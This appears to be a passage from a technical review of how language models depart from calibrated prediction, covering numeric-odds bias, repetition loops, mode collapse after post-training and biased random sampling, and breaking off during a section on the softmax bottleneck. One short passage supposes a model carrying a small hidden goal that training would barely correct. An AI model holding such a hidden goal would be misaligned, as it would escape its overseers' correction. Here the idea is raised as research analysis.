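Well before researchers studied entrainment, they noticed that models favour frequent words. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to give answers that were common in its training data, which they called "common-token bias". It also favoured answers that appeared often or late among the examples in its prompt. To correct these biases, they replaced the question with a meaningless entry such as "N/A", measured which answers the model still preferred, and rescaled its probabilities to cancel the preference.

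Prompts that state the odds test salience more directly because the text itself implies the right probabilities. In one example from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model has to predict the colour. Red should get 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Other prompts embed the numbers in short stories or ask for a number drawn evenly from a range. The tests cover eight open models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and four post-trained OpenAI models.

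Position and wording often mattered more than the numbers. GPT-4o mini tended to choose the first colour regardless of the numbers when white was second in the prompt, but the more numerous colour when white was first. In one example with 51 purple and 98 white items, the Llama-3.1-8B model gave purple a probability of 69%. With the colours swapped, to 51 white and 98 purple, it gave white only 3%. The correct probability for the smaller group was 34% in both cases.

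These patterns appear to come from instruction-tuned models, so they do not show that pretraining causes the same preferences. The results for base models are harder to interpret because, in the marble prompts, these models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%. Their calibration scores were poor, partly because a sentence about a marble's colour doesn't have to continue with the name of a colour.

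Base models did better at drawing a number from a range, where 82% to 96% of their probability went to valid numbers. Their most likely number got 28% on average, compared with 23% for a perfectly even choice and 66% in the instruction-tuned versions. In this task at least, the strong preference for one option mostly appeared after pretraining. However, a model can come close to an even spread just by being uncertain, so this is only modest evidence that base models use the numbers in the prompt.

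In the study, base models tended to be worse calibrated when the two numbers differed more in training frequency (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 with marbles and similar objects), but the frequencies may not be the cause. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so a big gap in frequency often goes with lopsided odds, such as 17 to 99. The base models divided their probability fairly evenly between the colours, which is a worse answer when the odds are lopsided. Several instruction-tuned models usually chose the more numerous colour, which is a better answer in those cases, and their correlations were negative. A test to separate the two explanations would have to vary the frequency of the numbers while keeping the odds fixed.

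## Repetition loops

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same words over and over, often until it reaches its length limit. The text becomes almost perfectly predictable, whereas text from plain sampling grows less predictable. In the best-known early study, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) treated loops mainly as a decoding problem. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages, and counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

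| Source of the text | Share ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k of 40 at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 assigned a typical probability of 67% to the tokens it generated, compared with 8% for the tokens in human writing. Plain sampling produced loops about as rarely as people do, but its text was much less predictable than human writing and often incoherent.

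### The likeliest text is not typical text

Decoding rules that search for likely text can cause repetition even when a model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose you flip a coin 100 times, and it lands heads with probability 60% each time. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time.

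A perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives heads a probability of 60% at every flip. Greedy decoding and beam search would both turn those probabilities into an unbroken run of heads. Sampling would produce a normal mixture of heads and tails.

Holtzman and colleagues instead argue that human writing is not the likeliest text because people avoid stating the obvious. They expect a model that predicts one word at a time to have trouble capturing this, so they doubt that larger models will solve the problem. People may well avoid the obvious, but the coin also shows a gap between the likeliest sequence and a typical one, and this explanation cannot apply to it. Any varied source has this gap, so better training cannot remove it.

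But the coin example doesn't fully explain loops. The most likely English text need not be repetitive, and could be a standard copyright notice. Coin flips are also independent, so the chance of heads is still 60% after 50 heads in a row. But Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the probability of a phrase rose each time it appeared, for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones.

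### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

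In all three sets, even the random strings, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. With further copies, the average probability rose until it levelled off. The share of tokens that were the model's top choice also rose, which makes greedy decoding increasingly likely to continue the loop.

Sentences that were initially more probable gained probability faster with repetition and levelled off at a higher value. Greedy decoding writes sentences made of likely words, so it tends to produce the sentences that repetition reinforces most. This explains how a loop can start without any unusual repetition in the prompt. The model writes a likely sentence, which makes that sentence more probable, and after one or two copies no other continuation is likelier.

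In Wikipedia text, about 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous sentence. When a language model continued Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text.

### Whether the rise is an error

A line that has appeared five times in a row is probably part of a document that repeats lines, such as a chant, song lyrics, an error log or spam. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut, and their reason is that people rarely repeat whole sentences. That overall rate does not determine what to predict once a text has already repeated itself.

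Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is repetitive, and each sentence in it has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. In all other documents, the chance of a repeat is 0.02%. For a document of unknown type, the correct probability of a repeat is about 0.03% at first, 28% after one repeat and 90% after two, where it levels off. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore show the same steep rise and plateau that Xu and colleagues measured.

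In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that supports this interpretation. They trained small networks from scratch on descriptions of walks through a simple graph. At each step of an ordinary walk, the walker had a 70% chance of moving on and a 30% chance of returning to the start. In one version of the training data, 1 walk in 1,000 instead went back and forth endlessly between the first two points.

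In networks trained on the version with looping walks, the predicted probability of returning to the start climbed towards 100% as a loop continued. Without the looping walks in the training data, it stayed roughly constant. The climb was a sensible inference from the data, because an ordinary walk goes back and forth once with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, while a looping walk does so every time. After five round trips, the chance that the walk is one of the rare looping ones is about 71%.

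The size of the rise could still be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained their model only on Wikipedia articles, few of which repeat whole sentences, so it may have generalised from repeated names and phrases. If so, it could easily overestimate how long a sentence will keep repeating. Checking this would require comparing predicted with actual repeats in real passages where a sentence has already appeared several times in a row, but Xu and colleagues report only the overall rate of 0.02%.

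Repeated sentences in the training corpus are usually intentional, so a model can correctly infer that it should continue the repetition. The same inference can cause trouble when the model continues its own text, because greedy decoding may have produced the repetition. The model cannot tell these cases apart from the words alone, so it keeps repeating. The same problem arises when plain sampling produces garbled text.

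Xu and colleagues also showed that further training can remove the rise. They trained the model on artificial documents that each repeated one sentence, teaching it to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. Half of the updates used this objective and the other half were ordinary training. With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity on human text improved from 25.7 to 24.3, although the extra ordinary training may be the reason.

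Removing the rise did not harm prediction on the Wikipedia test text, but this does not show that the rise was a mistake. The artificial documents are so unlike Wikipedia that the test score hardly reflects what happens in them. Ordinary training does little to push these probabilities up or down, as the theory of local loss optimality would predict for such rare contexts.

### Word transitions, training data and copying circuits

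The explanations for loops differ in how much they attribute to language itself, to the training corpus or to the network.

The simplest starts from which words follow which. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treat a model as a chain in which each word depends only on the one before. Let B be a table of these transition probabilities. Multiplying the table by itself k times gives the probabilities of moving from any word to any other in k steps. Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

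R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr(B²ᵏ) is the sum, over all words, of the probability of returning to that word after 2k steps. On average, ζn words can follow a given word. Under greedy decoding only one word can follow each word, so ζn is 1 and R can be infinite. For example, if "very" always leads to "good" and "good" always leads to "very", every term tr(B²ᵏ) in the sum for R is 2.

Fu and colleagues prove upper limits on R that grow when some words have a high "inflow", which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching a word from every other word. If 1,000 different words are each followed by "the" 40% of the time, they alone give "the" an inflow of 400. Each time a text returns to the same word, the same continuation may follow it again. Fu and colleagues reduced repetition in translation and language modelling by merging common word pairs that end in a high-inflow word into single tokens.

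This account explains why a text might return to an earlier word, but it can't explain self-reinforcement. In a chain where each word depends only on the one before it, a sentence is as probable after a hundred copies of itself as after one. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that use more context by assuming that departures from the chain are small, random and zero on average, but self-reinforcement is a large departure that is always toward more repetition.

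A second explanation is that loops come from repetition in the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes the main evidence in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. It comes from *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), in which Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the text in five datasets by how repetitive it was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output.

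To test for causation, Li and colleagues also randomly blocked the network's attention to repeated words during training. They then re-examined Fu and colleagues' remedy, which merges high-inflow word pairs. Merging only the repetitive high-inflow pairs worked about as well as merging all of them, while merging an equal number chosen at random did not help. This suggests that the remedy works because it removes repetition from the training text, not because it lowers inflow in general.

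The attention experiment is the strongest evidence that learning from repetition causes loops, but it does not separate the corpus's effect from the network's. Blocking attention to repeated words changes which text the network can learn from, and it also removes the examples that would train copying circuits.

Copying circuits are the third explanation, and they most directly explain self-reinforcement. Induction heads predict whatever followed the same words earlier. Once a sentence has repeated, each word in the next copy cues the one after it, and each copy adds another example to copy from. Vera Zúñiga cites two studies that connect these circuits to the training data. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated training data damages induction heads more than other parts of a network. In 2026, Aoyama and Wilcox found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training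 text determines whether induction heads form.

The second and third explanations are compatible, since repetitive text can train the circuits that later sustain a loop. Other researchers have looked for smaller components. According to Chen and Wang (*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, 2026), Yao and colleagues traced repetition to particular internal features in 2025, and Lazaridis and colleagues have since studied when changing a single neuron can stop a loop. A calibrated model would also have to detect that a text is repeating, so a neuron or feature that responds to repetition is not in itself a sign of a fault. It is more useful to ask whether it raises the probability of another copy too much.

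### Different loops have different causes

Mahaut and Franzon argued in 2025 that different mechanisms sustain different kinds of repetition in language models. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found a similar division by comparing loops of digits with loops of whole statements. They gave models 700 tasks likely to cause loops, including long division, square roots, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi.

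| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.57% | 1.71% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.57% | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained for reasoning | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, post-trained for reasoning | 17.14% | 44.86% |

Loops of digits were about equally common before and after post-training, which suggests that they come from pretraining. Loops of statements were rare in base models and much more common in reasoning models. Some of the digit loops may be correct, and therefore not departures from calibration, because the decimal expansion of a fraction such as 1/7 repeats forever.

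Duan and colleagues also found different triggers, although they studied these in post-trained models. Loops of digits tended to begin during long calculations, when digits already filled much of the context. Loops of statements began when a model could not solve a problem and kept starting new attempts with words such as "But" and "Wait". The model often repeated the same ideas in different words before it began repeating itself word for word.

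Once either kind of loop had begun, the models behaved similarly. Entropy fell almost to zero, and the internal states at the same word in successive copies became nearly identical. Duan and colleagues argue that loops persist because attention in these models goes mostly to the start of the text and the most recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are repetitive, the models have little else to draw on.

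### A census of seventeen models

Li and colleagues trained their own models, which allowed them to control the data but limited them to one kind of network. In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga took the opposite approach and compared 17 existing models without training any. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model two random tokens and nothing else.
2. Take the likeliest next token.
3. Drop the oldest token and predict again from the latest two.
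4. Continue until the sequence settles or starts to cycle.

Vera Zúñiga did this from 96 starting pairs for each model and counted how many ended at a token that predicts itself, such as a newline followed by endless newlines. A model is a "funnel" if at least 30% of starts end this way and at least 30% end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and these came from seven model families and five training corpora.

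Several model families were trained on the same public corpus, the Pile, which allowed a closer comparison. Two of them, Pythia and GPT-Neo, are both transformers, but 43% of starts ended at a self-predicting token in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, compared with only 5% in the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, were funnels, while none of the three GPT-Neo models, the largest with 2.7 billion, was a funnel.

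The GPT-Neo and Pythia models mostly reached the same endpoint, a newline, but behaved differently after it. In the largest GPT-Neo model, 59% of starts ended at the newline, a larger share than in some of the Pythia models. But GPT-Neo almost never repeated the newline indefinitely, whereas Pythia did. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines which token the sequences reach, but that something else about a model determines whether they keep repeating it.

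The census also tested the inflow explanation. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint was among the 10% of tokens with the highest inflow. But common words have high inflow because they are common. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model. This result counts against inflow as a separate cause and agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment on merging pairs.

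The census shows that, on this measure, neither the corpus nor the number of parameters is enough to determine whether a model gets stuck. It doesn't show what else matters, because the families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order. It also doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the effect. The closest it has to such a test is a comparison of Pythia with a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Both were funnels (46% and 43%), but the second version was trained for about one and a half passes over its smaller corpus, which brought some repetition back.

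A larger limitation is that the models received only two tokens at a time. Their predictions could not depend on how often a phrase had already appeared, so the census leaves out self-reinforcement. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the share of self-predicting endpoints fell to zero in four of six models. A nine-token prefix was also enough to change a model's class. The results therefore describe how models respond to fragments and may have little to do with loops of whole sentences in ordinary use.

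### When sampling cannot leave a loop

Whether a model starts a loop and whether it stays in one can depend on different features of its predictions. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write 1,000 texts and found the point where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens at that point with other likely candidates and let the model continue. With greedy decoding, the share of texts with loops fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

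Looping fell more steeply with top-p sampling, from 5.9% to 0.7%, but that comparison is less informative because sampling again from the same point would have avoided some loops by chance, even without the replacements. Greedy decoding always produces the same continuation from the same text, so its improvement must come from the changed tokens.

A loop continues only if the model samples the repeated token at every step, so a small change in that token's probability can greatly change how long the loop lasts. If the probability is 99% at each step, the loop has a 61% chance of lasting at least 50 more tokens, compared with 8% if the probability is 95%.

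Chen and Wang's study, from October 2026, works out when leaving becomes impossible. Let Qⱼ be the probability of completing another copy of the repeated text after j copies. After k copies, the probability of at least m more is

Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

If a model is in a ten-token loop and gives each repeated token a probability of 95%, the chance of another full copy under plain sampling is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of ten more copies in a row is about 0.6%. Under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, the repeated token is the only candidate because it reaches the threshold alone. The loop is then certain to continue for as long as the probability of each repeated token stays above 90%.

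When p is above one half, top-p sampling leaves the repeated token as the only option exactly when the model gives it a probability of at least p. Plain sampling always leaves other options, because every token keeps some probability. In 2020, Fu and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their theory, that truncation alone can make repetition worse.

Chen and Wang measured how often this happens by repeating sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. None were locked under plain sampling. All eleven models were post-trained, so these percentages may not hold for base models, but the rule for when a loop locks holds for any model because it follows from the definition of top-p.

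A loop can also last a long time without being locked. Chen and Wang had two of the models write 360 structured texts each, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Without truncation, 53 of Qwen3-4B's texts and 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until they reached the limit at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 24 and 0 at a temperature of 1. Truncation and low temperature cannot be the only causes, because Qwen3-4B still produced such loops when sampling from its unaltered probabilities.

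Many programs try to prevent loops by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a fixed penalty only raises the threshold for locking. Subtracting 3 from the repeated token's logit moves the threshold from 90% to 99.45%, which some models still exceed after enough repetitions. A penalty that keeps growing with the number of copies will eventually end the loop if tokens not yet in the text keep enough probability.

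Such penalties also suppress repetition that a text needs. DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse expressions. When the instructions required exact repetition, the share of successful responses fell from over 90% to about 10%.

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have become common again in reasoning models, but these models are post-trained to write long chains of thought, so their looping rates do not carry over to base models. Pipis and colleagues tested several reasoning models on a mathematics competition for school students. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate. Since the larger model rarely looped, Pipis and colleagues conclude that the smaller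 one had learned some of its probabilities wrongly. They used their graph-walking networks to demonstrate one way this can happen. At a fork with five branches, the training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. If a network cannot distinguish the correct branch from the others, its best prediction is 14% for each branch and 30% for returning to the start, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the network's lack of discrimination causes it to loop under greedy decoding.

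## Mode collapse in base and post-trained models

Mode collapse occurs when a model mostly produces a few kinds of output, although the target distribution has many. Suppose 1,000 people each continue the opening "Once upon a time" and set their stories in 300 different places. A model that writes 1,000 stories from the same opening and sets 900 of them in an enchanted forest has collapsed, even if each story is good. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produced only a few of the many kinds of pictures in its training data.

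Mode collapse is repetition across samples, whereas a loop is repetition within one text. In a thousand nearly identical stories, no single story may repeat a phrase, so the collapse shows only when one compares them. Mode collapse also differs from sampling at a low temperature, which keeps the candidates for each token in the same order and can be undone exactly by raising the temperature again. A model that always continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has not collapsed either, because its target distribution (for a base model, that of the training corpus) is just as concentrated.

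### An early report and its correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as janus, applied the term "mode collapse" to language models. It compared davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, and often gave each token in its reply a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely.

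Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text still followed the same template until it broke down into word salad. When janus changed the wording partway through a reply, the continuation often returned to the same final sentence. In the post, janus calls such endings "attractors" and reports finding none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

The post originally attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses that people are predicted to prefer. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. OpenAI had said only that its method was "similar but slightly different" and used the same feedback data. The comparison still suggests that the collapse arose after pretraining, but it doesn't identify the cause.

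### How much variety post-training removes

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo. When the models continued their own text, the RLHF versions gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base versions. The study also sampled 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts, with top-p adjusted so that both kinds of model used similarly varied wording. Even so, about a quarter of the RLHF continuations of a prompt shared an identical passage roughly a sentence long. Several shared passages often appeared in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

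On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models and predicted the text less well. A lower temperature would have sharpened their predictions everywhere, so it cannot explain this pattern.

Yang and colleagues measured concentration with the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token:

B = e^(H/N)

Here H is the total entropy of an output and N is its length in tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 is equivalent to about 249,000 equally likely openings, and a branching factor of 1.2 is equivalent to about 2.5.

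Part of this gap may come from the prompt format, because only the post-trained models received their prompts in a chat template, the layout that marks the turns of a conversation. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) asked fourteen post-trained models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver, but without it the same models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

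Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text that the base model could already produce. They tested this by generating text with the base version of Llama-3-70B and using a word from a small instruction-tuned model whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came near the start, and the branching factor then fell quickly. If this explanation is right, much of a base model's variety at the start of a response is reasonable uncertainty about what kind of document it is continuing.

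The branching factor counts differences in wording as well as in content. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures only differences in content. It uses a language model to label stories beginning "Once upon a time" by location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then measures the entropy of the labels. Instruction-tuned models had substantially lower entropy than base models, and larger tuned models usually had lower entropy than smaller ones.

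### Which stage removes it

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three kinds of post-training. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions were fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained with direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Think learned from written-out reasoning, and Instruct from a broader set of replies. The "RL-Zero" versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

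The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's average effect on this variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Demonstrations | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
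| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different outputs among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. In stories, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied, even though the variety of meaning fell by more than half.

Diversity dropped most during fine-tuning on demonstrations, which uses log loss, as pretraining does. All of Think's demonstrations came from two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to how similar those demonstrations were. A model that reproduces a narrow set of demonstrations has collapsed relative to the pretraining corpus, but not necessarily relative to the demonstrations.

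The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety. However, the RL-Zero versions solved only 50% to 61% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their training didn't reward better stories.

Some of the lost variety was among incorrect outputs. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety there was among correct outputs. The loss that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and under 10% on one set of programming problems.

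The post-training stage that reduces diversity most varies between models. In Yang and colleagues' test of story writing, training on demonstrations reduced the branching factor most in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (42.3%, against 20.5% for preference optimisation). In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference optimisation had the larger effect (25.6% against 14.9%). Yang and colleagues infer that each stage's effect depends on the training recipe and model size.

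### A study of style that found no significant difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Mahapatra measured the frequency of 24 markers of style, such as semicolons, headings and the phrase "delve into", in the output of 17 models, four of them trained for the study. Each frequency was then divided by the marker's frequency in a corpus of mostly human text. In four pairs of models, the average ratio changed by +1,194%, +174%, −14% and +138% from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. None of these changes was statistically significant (all p > 0.25), and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not cause the typical style of AI text.

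The +1,194% change failed a significance test, which suggests that the measure is noisy rather than that the two models behave alike. Most of the noise came from one marker, headings. The tuned OLMo model used them 2,097 times as often as its reference corpus, Dolma, and this ratio alone accounts for more than four fifths of the model's average. Headings were about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus used for most of the other models, as in Dolma, so the ratio would have been about 2.6 if measured against the Pile. The Mistral comparison also paired a base model with the tuned version of an earlier release.

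More importantly, the study measures average frequencies, not variety. A model could write the same essay 1,000 times and get a perfect score if that essay had the right number of semicolons. The results are therefore compatible with a large loss of variety after pretraining. The 15 prompts also all asked for analytical essays, while the reference corpora contain many kinds of document, so even human essays would use "in conclusion" more often than the corpora do. Mahapatra attributes much of the difference between models and corpora to this mismatch in context.

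In the study, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the Pile, which raises the question of whether base models overuse some phrases. But the Pile dates from 2020 and is only a stand-in for Llama's unpublished training text. The phrase may have been more common in that training text, and essays may use it more than other documents do.

### Random numbers and coin flips

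Requests for a random choice make a cleaner test, because many answers are known to be correct. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that models give to each whole number in a range, which avoids sampling noise. The prompts for base models included two solved examples with other ranges. Tuned models received the request in a chat template, with the start of the answer already filled in.

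All 15 pairs became less even after instruction tuning. For numbers from 1 to 30, Ansari reports these total variation distances from a perfectly even choice, where the maximum is 0.967:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
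| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. The OLMo base model gave its most likely number only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a uniform choice. The change in the most likely number is further evidence against a simple fall in temperature. Llama 3 writes each of these numbers as a single token, so a lower temperature would have raised the base model's probability for 25, but the most likely number changed to 14. Truncation was not responsible either, since top-p sampling at 0.95 typically changed the distances by only about 0.035.

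Base models still had some preferences, giving the two ends of a range only 30% to 60% of the probability they gave a typical number in between. This may not be an error, because people who name a "random" number don't choose evenly. Ansari cites pooled studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. A base model is trained to predict what people write after such a request, so its target is probably uneven too.

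The strongest preferences among the base models were in the Qwen family, where three models had distances between 0.44 and 0.50 and all three favoured 17. This may be because their training text included the output of assistants. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that ChatGPT's text is now so widespread that models without RLHF can pick up its habits. Ansari did not test this explanation. If it is right, these base models are accurately predicting text from models that had already collapsed.

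In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested models on a fair coin, drawing 200 answers from each. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was at a distance of 0.05 from an even split, meaning that one side came up 55% of the time, which could easily be chance. The tuned version was at 0.41, with one side coming up 91% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the distance was 0.11 in the base version and 0.34 in the tuned version.

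Base models did worse when the prompt asked for an uneven distribution over five options, such as 40%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 40%. Their distances were between 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.35 to 0.73 for the tuned models. These errors show that base models are not reliable samplers in general, but they are weak evidence of collapse because pretraining may not teach models to follow such instructions well.

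Post-training increased the error, but further pretraining did not. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203. Its instruction-tuned version had an average distance of 0.540. In OLMo 2, the average rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. When Jang and colleagues added different fractions of the weight changes from tuning to two base models, the error grew with the fraction.

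Nothing in these tests depends on which number or side comes up, so they don't show what base models do when the result of a coin flip would help or harm a character in a story.

### Topics from an almost empty prompt

A model's choice of topic might reveal a collapse that specific questions would not. Kwon and Zou gave sixteen models short openings, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, without a chat template, and collected 16,000 texts from each. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models wrote literature more than anything else (9.1%), DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the other families did (4.6%), and Qwen models produced many multiple-choice questions.

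Kwon and Zou suggest that such preferences reflect the training data. However, they tested no base models. Their list describes every model as instruction-tuned, reasoning or hybrid, and removing the chat template does not remove the effects of post-training. Some of the repetitive passages contained phrases typical of assistants, such as "let me know" and "feel free to". The results therefore can't show what pretraining alone produces.

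A base model that writes about some topics more often than others has not necessarily collapsed. If a quarter of the documents in its corpus were computer programs, a calibrated model given no prompt should write a program a quarter of the time. The share should be measured in documents, not tokens. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each and 99,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each. Novels make up about half of the tokens, but the model should start a novel only 1% of the time.

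Even a very short prompt affects which topics are likely. Kwon and Zou found more medicine and biology after openings such as "This paper discusses", as one would expect from a model trained on many abstracts. They also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which can remove rare ways to begin a text. A fair test would use a base model whose training corpus is public, sample whole documents from an empty context at temperature 1 without truncation, and compare their topics with those of the corpus.

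Pretraining should prevent a severe collapse of topics but may leave a milder imbalance. Suppose a corpus has ten equally common kinds of document, each 1,000 tokens long. If a model starts one kind 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its average loss is 1.85 nats per document higher than if it matched the corpus frequencies. If it instead starts one kind 20% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the others, the increase is only 0.037 nats per document, or about 0.00004 nats per token.

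## The case that the departures are separate limits

If the departures of base models are separate limits, each should have its own explanation in the data, the network or the training method. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A departure survives training only if correcting it is hard to represent or learn, if the correction would barely lower the loss, or if the error occurs in contexts outside the training data.
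2. Every known departure of base models meets at least one of these conditions.
3. The departures do not lean in any common direction that a goal would explain.

The premise about survival builds on the theory of local loss optimality from Nakkiran and colleagues, and a goal could survive under the same conditions. Suppose a model gives heads 51% instead of 50% whenever heads would help a character in a story. This raises the expected loss by 0.0002 nats per coin flip. If such a flip comes up once in a million tokens, training puts almost no pressure on the model to lose the bias. The argument against a goal therefore depends mostly on the premise about direction.

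### The softmax bottleneck

A given network cannot express every set of next-token probabilities. Before its last step, a language model reduces the context to a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, where d is the network's width. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of d numbers. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

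Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the true probabilities in three contexts are as follows:

| Context | Tea | Coffee | Water | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | (2.08, 0) |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | (0, 2.08) |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% | (−2.08, −2.08) |

A network of width 2 can match this table by giving tea the numbers (1, 0), coffee (0, 1) and water (0, 0). In context A, the logits are 2.08, 0 and 0. Since e^2.08 is about 8, tea is eight times as probable as each of the others. The other two rows work the same way.

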